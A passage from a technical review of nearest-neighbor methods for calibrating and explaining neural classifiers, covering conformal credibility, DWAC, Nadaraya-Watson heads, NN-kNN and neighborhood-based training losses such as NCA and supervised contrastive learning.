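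Papernot and McDaniel concede that softmax confidence appears better calibrated at first, because its bars are closer to the diagonal. They reply that softmax confidence is above 0.8 for almost all the test data, whereas credibility uses the available range on datasets such as SVHN, where more images are hard to classify. This spread is weak evidence, because p-values spread across the range for any nonconformity score without many ties, including random numbers. Stronger evidence would be that wrong predictions collect at the low end, and do so more than with softmax confidence. A direct test would rank the same predictions by each measure and compare how well the two rankings separate errors from correct answers. They report no such ranking for ordinary test images.

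Their search for mislabeled images is better evidence that credibility is informative. They looked for test images that DkNN labeled differently from the dataset, but with high credibility. The results included a 4 labeled as a 9 in MNIST and a 5 labeled as a 1 in SVHN. Others were ambiguous, including two house-number images whose label belonged to a partly visible digit at the edge. In these cases, the dataset's label was wrong or at least debatable. However, they found no mislabeled traffic signs, and they did not compare these results with images for which the softmax head confidently predicted a label different from the dataset's.

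A fairer comparison would put both measures on the same scale, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) does to combine them. Its neighbor signal is the distance from an input's feature vector to its 100th nearest neighbor among stored examples of the predicted class. The method converts this distance into a percentile by comparing it with the distances of validation inputs that the network classified correctly, then does the same with softmax confidence. For a network that usually gives 0.999, a softmax confidence of 0.97 might fall in the lowest tenth. Converting to percentiles can therefore also give softmax confidence the even spread that Papernot and McDaniel count in favor of credibility.

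The resulting percentiles do not have the coverage guarantee for ordinary inputs, because the comparison group contains only correct predictions. CONFIDE avoids this problem because Vellore and Jha filter only its stored training examples by correctness. They leave its calibration set unfiltered, since filtering it would break exchangeability.

### Individual inputs, rare classes and shifted data

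The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. If the prediction set for one photograph at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is {cat}, the chance that the photograph shows a cat may be far above or below 90%. An empty set is always an error, so the share of empty sets affects how often the other sets are right. Card and colleagues give the example of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ with 20% of the sets empty. The empty sets then account for the whole expected error rate, so most of the remaining predictions should be right. If no sets were empty, the 20% of errors could fall anywhere among the predictions.

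The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 750 calibration examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the coverage with a single set typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point.

Averaging over classes can do more harm. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, a method can reach 90% coverage by always including the common label and never the rare one. Vellore and Jha found nearly this with BERT-tiny on BoolQ, where the model answers "true" to most questions whose correct answer is "false". Coverage over all questions was almost exactly as expected, but coverage of the "false" class was far too low. Average credibility was still 0.576 on the "false" questions, compared with 0.645 on the "true" ones, and average conformal confidence was 0.865 compared with 0.894. Someone who read these scores as probabilities would hardly notice how badly the model did on the "false"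 questions.

The usual remedy is class-conditional calibration, which compares a candidate label only with calibration examples of that class. If the examples within each class are exchangeable, the guarantee then holds for each class separately. On BoolQ, this greatly improved coverage of "false", but coverage still fell somewhat short at low error rates. With exchangeable data, only chance variation could cause such a shortfall, so a persistent one suggests that the calibration and test examples differed systematically.

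Class-conditional calibration also needs more data. Papernot and McDaniel used 850 calibration images for 43 kinds of traffic sign, or about 20 per class. With 20 examples, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the method could never exclude a label at an error rate of 4%.

If new inputs come from a different source than the calibration set, such as a new camera, exchangeability fails and the theorem no longer guarantees coverage. Detecting such inputs was a main purpose of DkNN, but no theorem ensures that they receive low credibility, so this has to be tested by experiment.

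### Conformal scores from the hidden layers of language models

Every score is valid on exchangeable data, so neighbor scores offer an advantage only if they give smaller sets or better predictions. Vellore and Jha compared CONFIDE's distance ratio with conformal scores computed from softmax probabilities, using language tasks and four models with 2 to 24 main blocks. Their main measure is "correct efficiency". With two labels, the formula they print for it cannot exceed 0.5, but many of their reported values do. The reported figures therefore appear to be the share of test inputs whose set contains only the correct label.

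| Model and task | Softmax score | CONFIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, duplicate questions (QQP) | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| BERT-small, paraphrases (MRPC) | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| RoBERTa-base, paraphrases (MRPC) | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, entailment (MNLI) | 85.0% | 85.1% |

The gains in the table are largest for the two small models, where the best layer was often an intermediate one. This may be because a small model's last layer discards distinctions that an earlier layer still makes. The larger gains may also be due to selection, since Vellore and Jha searched over layers and numbers of neighbors to find CONFIDE's best settings, whereas the softmax score had only a temperature to adjust.

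Higher accuracy can also hide a failure to recognize one of the classes. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, CONFIDE raised BERT-tiny's accuracy from 58.6% to 69.0%. But about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" would do about as well. Coverage of the "unacceptable" class fell to zero at every error rate above 0.25, which suggests that CONFIDE was almost always answering "acceptable".

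### Recalibrating softmax probabilities with neighbors

Neighbors can also produce actual probabilities, if the method uses the labels around an input to correct the softmax output. Temperature scaling applies the same correction everywhere, so two inputs with identical scores get identical probabilities even if the network is reliable around one and unreliable around the other. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, propose a local correction called LAPE. It finds the $m$ calibration examples nearest to the input in a learned feature space and computes a smoothed frequency for each of the $K$ classes:

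$$\tilde{p}(k) = \frac{\text{number of neighbors with label } k + 1/K}{m + 1}$$

It then mixes this frequency with the network's probability $\pi(k)$, which another method may already have calibrated:

$$\hat{p}(k) = (1 - a)\,\pi(k) + a\,\tilde{p}(k)$$

Suppose there are three classes, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, and four of the five neighbors are cats. The smoothed frequency of "cat" is 0.72, and with $a = 0.3$ the corrected probability is 0.88. LAPE sets $m$ and $a$ separately for each input, using the values that best predict the labels of nearby calibration examples.

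LAPE looks for neighbors among calibration examples because the learned representation can separate classes more widely for training examples than for new ones. In a simulation with 100-dimensional inputs, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the centers of two classes. In the raw data, it was nearly the same for training and held-out examples (2.51 and 2.52). In the learned representation, it was 3.66 for training examples and 2.98 for held-out ones. DkNN's votes come from training examples, so they may be more unanimous than the data warrant. The p-values correct for this by comparing against held-out scores, but a raw conformity score, the share of neighbors that agree, is not corrected.

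The simulation also shows where neighbors help. The true probabilities were known, so Wang and colleagues could measure the average error of each estimate directly:

| Test inputs | Softmax | Label frequency of 50 neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Near the class boundary | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| All | 0.094 | 0.106 |

Neighbor frequencies were better for ambiguous inputs and worse overall, which is why LAPE adjusts the softmax output and doesn't replace it. The benefit also tends to shrink when distances become less informative. In another simulation, adding LAPE to temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 3.6% with 10-dimensional features and by 1.7% with 200-dimensional ones. (Log loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true label, so it penalizes both wrong answers and badly chosen probabilities.)

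Log loss and calibration error can move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean photographs, calibrated it on labeled, very noisy ones, and tested it on images with the same kind of noise. Adding LAPE to temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 27% and more than doubled the accuracy, but made the expected calibration error almost five times as large. Temperature scaling had probably matched low confidence to low accuracy, and LAPE then raised the accuracy much more than the confidence. The labeled noisy images were effectively new training data, so this result is only weak evidence of how LAPE would handle noise without labeled examples.

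Other methods change the representation as well as the probabilities. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) call a classifier locally calibrated if its probabilities for every input are close to the distance-weighted label frequencies around that input. Their method, LoCal Nets, learns a smaller feature space and new class scores that bring these probabilities and frequencies closer together. With a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average local calibration error by about 36% and the maximum by about 64%. Its training objective is close to these measures, so a large improvement is less surprising than it would be on an unrelated measure.

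Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, use neighbors only during training. Their method, NeSCal, links each training example to its ten nearest neighbors and adds a penalty when the network gives linked examples different probabilities. The penalty compares predictions with each other and ignores the labels, which limits what it can correct. Suppose two neighboring inputs each have an 80% chance of being classified correctly. If the network's confidence is 0.95 on one and 0.65 on the other, averaging gives the correct value for both. If it is 0.95 on both, averaging changes nothing. More generally, let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the true chances of being right, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ the errors in confidence. For neighbors with the same predicted label, Horowitz and Gal prove that averaging reduces the expected squared error only if

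$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_i - e_j)^2\bigr]$$

For smoothing to help, the neighbors' errors must differ by more than their true probabilities do. Overconfidence that the neighbors share cancels out of the right-hand side, so smoothing can't remove it.

The experiments fit this analysis. NeSCal had a lower log loss than ordinary training in all eleven main settings, but it compared less well with other training methods on calibration error. Temperature scaling can correct much of the shared overconfidence. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest log loss of all the training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings.

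## Predicting by a weighted sum of training labels: deep weighted averaging

Card and colleagues train a deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) from the start to predict from its training examples, whereas DkNN looks up neighbors in a conventionally trained network. DWAC gives each training example a weight that falls with its distance from the input, and the probability of a class is the share of the total weight that comes from examples of that class.

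### From kernel regression to a classifier

The formula comes from a method for estimating averages that Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published separately in 1964. Suppose $y$ is a number, such as the price of a house, and we want its average value for houses with features $x$. If we knew the joint density $p(x, y)$, the answer would be

$$m(x) = \frac{\int y\,p(x, y)\,dy}{\int p(x, y)\,dy}$$

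In practice the density is unknown, so the method replaces it with a sum of small bumps, one centered on each of the $t$ training examples. Each bump is the product of a kernel $K(x, x_i)$, which is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$, and a second kernel centered on the label $y_i$. Integrating over $y$ turns the second kernel into $y_i$ in the numerator and 1 in the denominator, which leaves a weighted average of the training labels:

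$$\hat{m}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i\,K(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} K(x, x_j)}$$

For classification, $y_i$ becomes 1 if example $i$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The average of such a variable is the probability of class $k$.

DWAC applies this formula to a network's output vectors, because distances between raw images or texts mean little. The network computes $f(x)$ as usual, and a last linear layer turns it into $h = Wf(x) + b$. A softmax head would need one entry of $h$ for each class, but here $h$ can have any length. The predicted probability is

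$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\,w(h, h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} w(h, h_j)}, \qquad w(h, h_i) = \exp\left(\frac{-\|h - h_i\|^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Users of kernel regression normally tune it, but Card and colleagues fix it at ½, so an example at distance $d$ has weight $\exp(-d^2)$. The network can make up for any fixed choice by rescaling its vectors. Doubling all of them multiplies every squared distance by four, which has the same effect as dividing $\sigma$ by four. With $\sigma$ at ½, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 3 about 0.0001.

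### Training with the example left out

Training minimizes the log loss. The exact probabilities depend on every training example, and all their vectors change whenever the weights of the network change, so computing them at each step would be far too slow. Card and colleagues therefore estimate each probability from the other examples in the same minibatch $\mathcal{B}$, the small random group that the network processes together:

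$$\hat{P}(y_j = k \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B} \setminus \{j\}} \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\,w(h_j, h_i)}{\sum_{l \in \mathcal{B} \setminus \{j\}} w(h_j, h_l)}$$

The sums leave out example $j$ itself. Its distance to itself is zero, so it would otherwise give the largest possible weight to its own correct label. The network could then bring the loss close to zero by moving all the examples far apart, without learning which ones are alike.

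If no other example in the minibatch has the label $y_j$, the estimated probability is zero and the loss is infinite. This is a problem when there are many classes: with 200 equally common classes and 128 examples in a minibatch, it would happen to more than half of the examples. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernNCA, a classifier that uses nearly the same prediction formula, taken from a 2004 method called neighborhood components analysis. At each training step, ModernNCA compares the minibatch with a fresh random sample of the whole training set instead of only with itself. Sampling 30% to 50% of the training set gave better results than using all of it, perhaps because the network learns to cope with varying neighborhoods.

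Training DWAC took about 50% longer per epoch (one pass through the training data) than training an equivalent softmax model, and needed a similar number of epochs. Comparing all pairs in a minibatch added little time. Most of the extra time went into recomputing the vectors of all training examples after each epoch to measure accuracy on held-out data. After training, the classifier only has to store the final vectors and labels. The ten-number vectors for 54,000 clothing images take about 2 megabytes, compared with 3.8 gigabytes for the all-layer DkNN store on a digit dataset of similar size.

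### Relative and absolute weight

Suppose there are three training examples, two of class A and one of class B. The table shows their weights for one input and for a second input whose squared distance to each example is larger by 4.

| Example | Squared distance | Weight | Squared distance + 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.905 | 4.1 | 0.0166 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.607 | 4.5 | 0.0111 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.368 | 5.0 | 0.0067 |
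| Summed weight of A | | **1.51** | | **0.028** |
| Probability of A | | **0.80** | | **0.80** |

The second input is at least two units from every training example, yet it gets the same probabilities. Adding 4 to every squared distance multiplies every weight by $e^{-4}$, and the division cancels this factor. The softmax head has the same defect.

Moving still farther away can even make the probabilities more extreme. If an input's vector is $ru$, where $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $r$ grows, the squared distances to two training examples differ by

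$$\|ru - h_i\|^2 - \|ru - h_j\|^2 = -2r\,u \cdot (h_i - h_j) + \|h_i\|^2 - \|h_j\|^2$$

This gap grows in proportion to $r$, so the example farthest along the direction $u$ ends up with nearly all the weight, and the probability of its class approaches 1. Replacing the softmax head with a weighted average does not by itself prevent high confidence far from the training data.

The summed weight of class A does register the difference, because it falls from 1.51 to 0.028. Card and colleagues therefore propose the sum before division, with a minus sign, as a nonconformity score for the conformal procedure:

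$$\eta(x, k) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\,w(h, h_i)$$

The sum has no natural scale, but the procedure only needs to compare it with the sums of held-out examples. For instance, a DWAC trained on census data predicted with high probability that a 30-year-old cleaner earned more than $50,000 a year, but gave the prediction low credibility. Her five nearest training examples all had that label, but their weights ranged from 0.46 to 0.88, while the five largest weights for a more typical person were all 0.999. All five of her neighbors reported capital gains of $99,999, as she did, which suggests the basis of the prediction.

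On ordinary inputs this score is slightly less efficient than one based on probabilities, as the coverage test on Fashion MNIST showed. This is probably because the sum depends on how many training examples are nearby as well as on their labels. An unusual pair of trousers has few close neighbors, so its summed weight is low even if no other class is near it. A common class also tends to have larger sums than a rare one because it has more examples to add up. Class-conditional calibration would correct for this, but Card and colleagues leave it to future work. They accept the small loss of efficiency because the score is more useful on data unlike the training set.

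### Accuracy and calibration against a softmax head

Card and colleagues compared DWAC with softmax models of the same size on three tabular, two image and four text datasets, averaging results over five training runs. They measured calibration error as the mean absolute gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Dataset | Accuracy: softmax | Accuracy: DWAC | Calibration error: softmax | Calibration error: DWAC |
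|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census data) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Subjectivity (sentences) | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Stack Overflow (question titles) | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
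| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Only Covertype shows a clear gap in accuracy. On each of the other datasets, the difference is within the variation between training runs, and Card and colleagues call the two models indistinguishable there. But DWAC scored lower on all nine datasets. If the two models were equally accurate, the chance of the same one scoring lower every time would be 1 in 256. DWAC is therefore probably slightly less accurate, by an average of about 0.15 percentage points outside Covertype.

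DWAC had the lower calibration error on four datasets and the higher on five, including all three tabular ones, where its error was 1.5 to 2 times the other model's. Both models were fairly well calibrated on every dataset.

Shortening the output vector often does not reduce accuracy. On Fashion MNIST, DWAC matched the softmax model's accuracy with fewer than ten output dimensions and lost a little accuracy with only two. With a two-dimensional output, anyone can plot the training set exactly as the classifier uses it. In the Fashion MNIST plot, the kinds of footwear lie close together, and shirts lie in the middle of related garments such as T-shirts and pullovers.

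The models in this comparison were modest, and the tabular ones had only three layers. Weighted averaging does much better on tabular data with a stronger design, such as ModernNCA. Ye, Yin and colleagues compared it with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on 300 datasets. ModernNCA was significantly better on 114, significantly worse on 105, and tied on 81. In an experiment with a simpler linear version, weighting all examples by distance ranked slightly better than an ordinary vote of the nearest few.

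Results were less favorable in a later tabular benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), where weighted averaging was competitive but not the best method. With both methods tuned and combined into ensembles, ModernNCA had an Elo rating of 1435 and CatBoost 1489, so ModernNCA would be expected to win about 42% of direct comparisons. ModernNCA also took almost three times as long to train.

### The full sum and the short list

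A complete list of training labels and weights is an exact account of DWAC's output, because the classifier only adds and divides the weights after computing the vectors. Being a sum over training examples is not enough to make an account readable, however. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, build on a classic result that any linear layer trained by gradient descent has such a form. Each training step $s$ adds to the layer's weight matrix the product of an error signal $v_s$ and the layer's input $x_s$. After $S$ steps, the output for a new input $q$ is therefore

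$$W_S\,q = W_0\,q + \sum_{s=1}^{S} v_s\,(x_s \cdot q)$$

The output of the linear layer in an ordinary softmax head can also be written exactly as a weighted sum over training examples. But that sum combines error signals instead of labels, its weights can be negative, and each example appears once for every pass through the data. DWAC gives each example a single positive weight, applied to a label that a person can check.

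Even so, a list of 54,000 weights is too long to read, so the usual explanation shows only the nearest few examples. This is an approximation because the omitted examples also count. The examples shown guarantee the predicted label only if their leading class is ahead of every other class by more than the total weight of the omitted examples. In the three-example case, the nearest example has a weight of 0.905 and the other two total 0.974, so the nearest alone does not guarantee the label. The nearest two are enough, because both are in class A and their weights total 1.51, while the third has a weight of 0.368. However, using only those two would give class A a probability of 1 instead of 0.80.

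With real data, Card and colleagues found that the label of most inputs is certain only after counting a substantial proportion of the training set. Distant examples have small weights, but these add up, so 50,000 examples with an average weight of 0.001 outweigh ten neighbors with a weight of 1 each. In practice the distant examples rarely all belong to the same rival class, so a short list usually gives the same label as the full model. The table shows how often the $k$ nearest examples alone did so.

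| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Adult Income | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Covertype | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Agreement tends to be lowest on the datasets where the classifier is least accurate. On Covertype, even with 100 neighbors, the predicted label differs from the full model's for about one input in six. The disagreements are probably mostly on close decisions, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

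### The Nadaraya-Watson head and its support sets

One way to shorten the list without approximating is to let fewer examples vote. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, predict from a chosen "support set" $S$ that may be much smaller than the training set. With $g(x)$ as the network's final representation and $\tau$ as a temperature, normally 1, the weights are

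$$w(x, x_i) = \frac{\exp(-\|g(x) - g(x_i)\| / \tau)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(-\|g(x) - g(x_j)\| / \tau)}$$

Because the distance is not squared, the differences between an input's distances to the support examples level off as the input moves away from the data in a fixed direction. The probabilities then settle at fixed values instead of approaching 0 and 1, but they still can't show that the input is far away.

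During training on the smaller datasets, each image gets its own random support set of ten others. After training, the user can choose among four kinds of support set:

- **Full:** the whole training set.
- **Random:** the same number of random examples from each class.
- **Cluster:** the centers of clusters in each class's training vectors.
- **Closest cluster:** the real training example nearest to each cluster center.

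With one cluster per class, a classifier for 200 bird species adds up only 200 terms. Each prediction took 4.05 milliseconds, almost the same as with a softmax head, compared with 7.76 milliseconds using the full set of 5,794 images. Cluster centers are averages of vectors, so there are no photographs of them for a person to look at. Using the closest real images instead provides photographs, but it raised the error on birds from 46.6% to 47.8%.

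The next table compares a softmax head with a Nadaraya-Watson head that uses one cluster per class, both on a ResNet-18 network. All figures are percentages, and the softmax head comes first.

| Dataset | Error | Expected calibration error | The same after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 49.8 / 46.6 | 20.2 / 6.1 | 2.7 / 2.5 |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 37.4 / 38.1 | 16.0 / 4.0 | 2.2 / 1.9 |
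| Flowers, 102 species | 47.0 / 42.9 | 22.3 / 19.8 | 4.4 / 2.7 |
| Aircraft, 100 models | 49.4 / 39.9 | 24.6 / 12.1 | 4.4 / 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.9 / 27.7 | 15.4 / 19.4 | not reported |

The large advantage in calibration mostly disappears once both heads use temperature scaling. The gains in accuracy on birds, flowers and aircraft come from networks trained from random weights on few images, so about half of their predictions are wrong.

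Results from Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, suggest that the gains may not carry over to stronger networks. With a ResNet-50 already trained on other images, the Nadaraya-Watson head reached 85.2% accuracy on the dog breeds, and a standard classifier reached 87.2%. On chest X-rays, their balanced accuracies were 79.3% and 79.8%, respectively.

The choice of support set can also affect which features the network learns. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023) selected support sets by the environment the training images came from. On Camelyon-17, a dataset of tissue images, the nearest neighbors then came from a wider mix of environments. This is indirect evidence that the network relied less on features specific to one environment.

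### Support influence

Wang and Sabuncu also measure how much each support example helps or harms a prediction. If an example $s$ with normalized weight $w_s$ drops out, the other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1 - w_s)$. The support influence of $s$ is the resulting change in the log loss. Let $P_y$ be the probability of the true label with the full support set. Then

$$I(s) = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{1 - w_s}{1 - w_s / P_y} & \text{if } s \text{ has the true label} \\[2ex] \log(1 - w_s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

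A positive value means removing the example would raise the loss, so the example helps. In the three-example case, if A is the true label, the influences are 0.26 and 0.12 for the two A examples and −0.22 for the B example. Removing the nearest A example would lower the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.62, and removing the B example would raise it to 1.

These figures are exact because removing an example changes only the sum. The better-known influence functions of Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang estimate how removing an example from the training data would change the network, which requires assumptions that deep networks often violate. Support influence avoids those assumptions because it measures only the effect on the sum and keeps the network's vectors fixed, even though the removed example helped shape them.

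Support influence also adds little to the weights beyond the true label. An appendix to the paper proves that ranking by support influence is the same as ranking by weight among examples with the true label, and the reverse among the others. Because the measure requires the true label, it is useful for finding errors in a labeled dataset but not for explaining a new prediction. In one case, the classifier misclassified a Barberton daisy as a sunflower. The most harmful support images were similar-looking sunflowers, and the most helpful were daisies of other colors. Wang and Sabuncu conclude that color and shape caused the error.

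### When no example is close

Wolf and colleagues criticize the Nadaraya-Watson head because its weights always add up to one, so a training image can appear similar to the input in the explanation even if none is. Their classifier, SIC, compares the input with a few support vectors from each class and adds up the similarities without dividing by a total. Each class gets its own yes-or-no probability, so all can be low, and several can be high if a photograph shows several objects. SIC also marks the pixels that contribute to each similarity, which a list of neighbors can't do. On the dog breeds, SIC was 83.5% accurate and the Nadaraya-Watson head was 85.2% accurate.

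NN-kNN, a model by Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, gives each stored example, or case, a radius. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the input and case $c$ in feature $j$. The activation of the case and the score of class $k$ are

$$a_c = \sigma^*\Bigl(b_c - \sum_j u_{cj}\,\delta_j\Bigr), \qquad S_k = \sum_{c} v_c\,a_c\,\mathbf{1}[y_c = k]$$

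The function $\sigma^*$ is a rescaled sigmoid that makes a case's activation close to 1 when the input is identical to it and close to 0 when the input is beyond the radius $b_c$. An input far from every case therefore activates almost none of them, whereas DkNN would still return $k$ neighbors. Training adjusts the radius $b_c$, the case weight $v_c$ and the feature weights $u_{cj}$. To limit the number of parameters, the model builds each case's feature weights by mixing a few shared sets of weights.

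The shared sets of feature weights help when different features matter in different regions. Ye, Leake and colleagues made a dataset of points whose class depends only on horizontal position on one side and only on vertical position on the other. NN-kNN reached at most 76.4% accuracy with one set of weights and 93.2% with four, while an ordinary neural network reached 67.3%. On photographs and text, extra sets made no significant difference, probably because the network's layers already supply suitable features.

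On larger datasets, NN-kNN roughly matched small neural networks, with accuracies of 68.8% against 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 86.7% against 87.5% on SVHN. These baselines are weak, since the softmax model that Card and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 89.8%. Ye, Leake and colleagues stopped training both NN-kNN and the baselines when test accuracy stopped improving, so all their figures are somewhat optimistic.

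NN-kNN did much worse when it could not adjust the network that produced its image features. On CIFAR-10 it reached 58.5%, while plain k-NN reached 64.7% with the same features. Ye, Leake and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to NN-kNN comparing each input with only 500 sampled cases. That sample is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so another sample could produce a different explanation for the same photograph.

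The learned parameters also make the explanations harder to read than those of DWAC. A distant case with a large radius can count for more than a close one with a small radius, so the most activated cases are not necessarily the most similar. The short lists have the same problem as before. For the sentence "I loved looking at this movie", NN-kNN correctly predicted "positive", but neither of the two most activated cases that Ye, Leake and colleagues show had that label. One was labeled "very positive" and the other "negative". They have not yet formally tested whether such cases help people understand a prediction, and Card and colleagues also left that test to future work.

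## Training a network so that neighbors are informative

DWAC's training loss depends on the distances between examples, so training moves an example closer to others of its class. An ordinary network's loss depends only on the class scores, and very different arrangements of the training examples can produce the same scores.

Suppose the final representation has two numbers. The softmax head uses the first number as the score for "cat" and its negative as the score for "dog". Two cats lie at (3, 0) and (3, 10), and a dog lies at (−3, 0). The head does not use the second number, so it gives both cats a probability of 0.998 for "cat". But the first cat is 6 units from the dog and 10 from the other cat, so its nearest neighbor has the wrong label.

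Real networks usually do better than this, as DkNN's accuracy shows. But a network can group examples by class without placing similar cases within a class near each other. Once it separates cats from dogs by a wide margin, moving two Siamese cats closer to each other than to a tabby barely reduces the log loss. Several other training objectives act directly on the distances between examples.

### Neighborhood components analysis

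Neighborhood components analysis (NCA) learns a distance that makes k-NN accurate. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues (2004), in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, wanted to minimize the number of training examples that k-NN misclassifies when each is left out in turn. Gradient-based training can't do this directly, because the number jumps when a neighbor changes and otherwise stays constant. In NCA, each example $i$ therefore picks another example $j$ at random, with closer examples more likely, and copies its label:

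$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\|Ax_i - Ax_j\|^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|Ax_i - Ax_k\|^2)}, \qquad p_i = \sum_{j \neq i:\, y_j = y_i} p_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that example $i$ copies the right label. Training adjusts the matrix $A$ to maximize the sum of all $p_i$, which is the expected number of correct labels.

As in DWAC, rescaling the vectors changes how quickly the weights fall with distance, so the scale of $A$ determines how many neighbors effectively count. If the two nearest examples are at squared distances of 1 and 2, the nearer one is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the other, and doubling $A$ makes it 55 times as likely. Because NCA learns the scale of $A$, it learns something like the best value of $k$ along with the distance.

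A common alternative maximizes the sum of $\log p_i$, which puts much more weight on outliers. Raising one example's $p_i$ from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the plain sum but 2.3 to the sum of logs. Goldberger and colleagues found that the two objectives gave very similar results.

Under either objective, a class can form several separate clusters, because an example only needs some members of its class nearby. In one test, Goldberger and colleagues arranged five classes in concentric rings and added a third dimension of noise. NCA found the projection that shows the rings, while principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, kept the noise.

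In *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007) replaced the matrix with a deep network that turns each MNIST digit into 30 numbers. They first trained the layers without labels and then adjusted them with the NCA objective. With three neighbors, k-NN on these 30 numbers misclassified 1.00% of the test digits. The best comparable error rates they cite are 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for a conventionally trained network. The plain sum worked slightly better than the sum of logs, and they attribute this to the plain sum's tolerance of outliers.

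On tabular data, the sum of logs did slightly better in the experiments behind ModernNCA. Ye and colleagues changed the original linear method one part at a time and ranked the variants on 27 classification datasets. Allowing the projection to have more dimensions than the input helped most, improving the average rank from 4.40 to 3.71. The extra dimensions don't let a linear projection express any new distances, so they probably help by making training easier. Switching to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, improved the rank to 3.30, and using the sum of logs improved it to 3.19.

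The full ModernNCA was significantly better than plain k-NN on 79% of the 300 datasets and significantly worse on 14%. ModernNCA also encodes numerical features differently, so the learned distance may not account for the whole gap.

The full NCA objective, like DWAC's exact probabilities, requires a lot of computation when training on large datasets. According to *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), one earlier image classifier approximated the loss by storing a vector for every training image, which took considerable extra memory. Most later methods compare only the examples within a batch.

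### The soft nearest neighbor loss and its temperature

The soft nearest neighbor loss applies the log form of NCA to the representations $h_i$ in a batch of $b$ examples. It also adds a temperature $T$:

$$\ell_{sn} = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i:\, y_j = y_i} \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / T)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|h_i - h_k\|^2 / T)}$$

At $T = 1$, this is the loss that DWAC minimizes on each minibatch.

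In a batch of three cats and one dog, one cat, the anchor, might have squared distances of 0.2 and 3.0 to the other cats and 2.0 to the dog. At $T = 1$, its chance of copying the right label is 0.87. At $T = 0.1$, only the nearest example matters and the chance is almost 1. At $T = 10$, the distances hardly matter and the chance is 0.68, close to the two-thirds share of cats among the other examples. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the chance depend more on the closest neighbor's label and less on the layout of the whole batch.

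### Supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, make two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping it or changing its colors. The network turns each copy into a vector $z_i$ of length 1. If $P(i)$ is the set of other copies with the same label as copy $i$, the loss for copy $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

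The second copy of each image ensures that $P(i)$ is never empty, which avoids the infinite loss that DWAC can have when a class appears only once in a minibatch.

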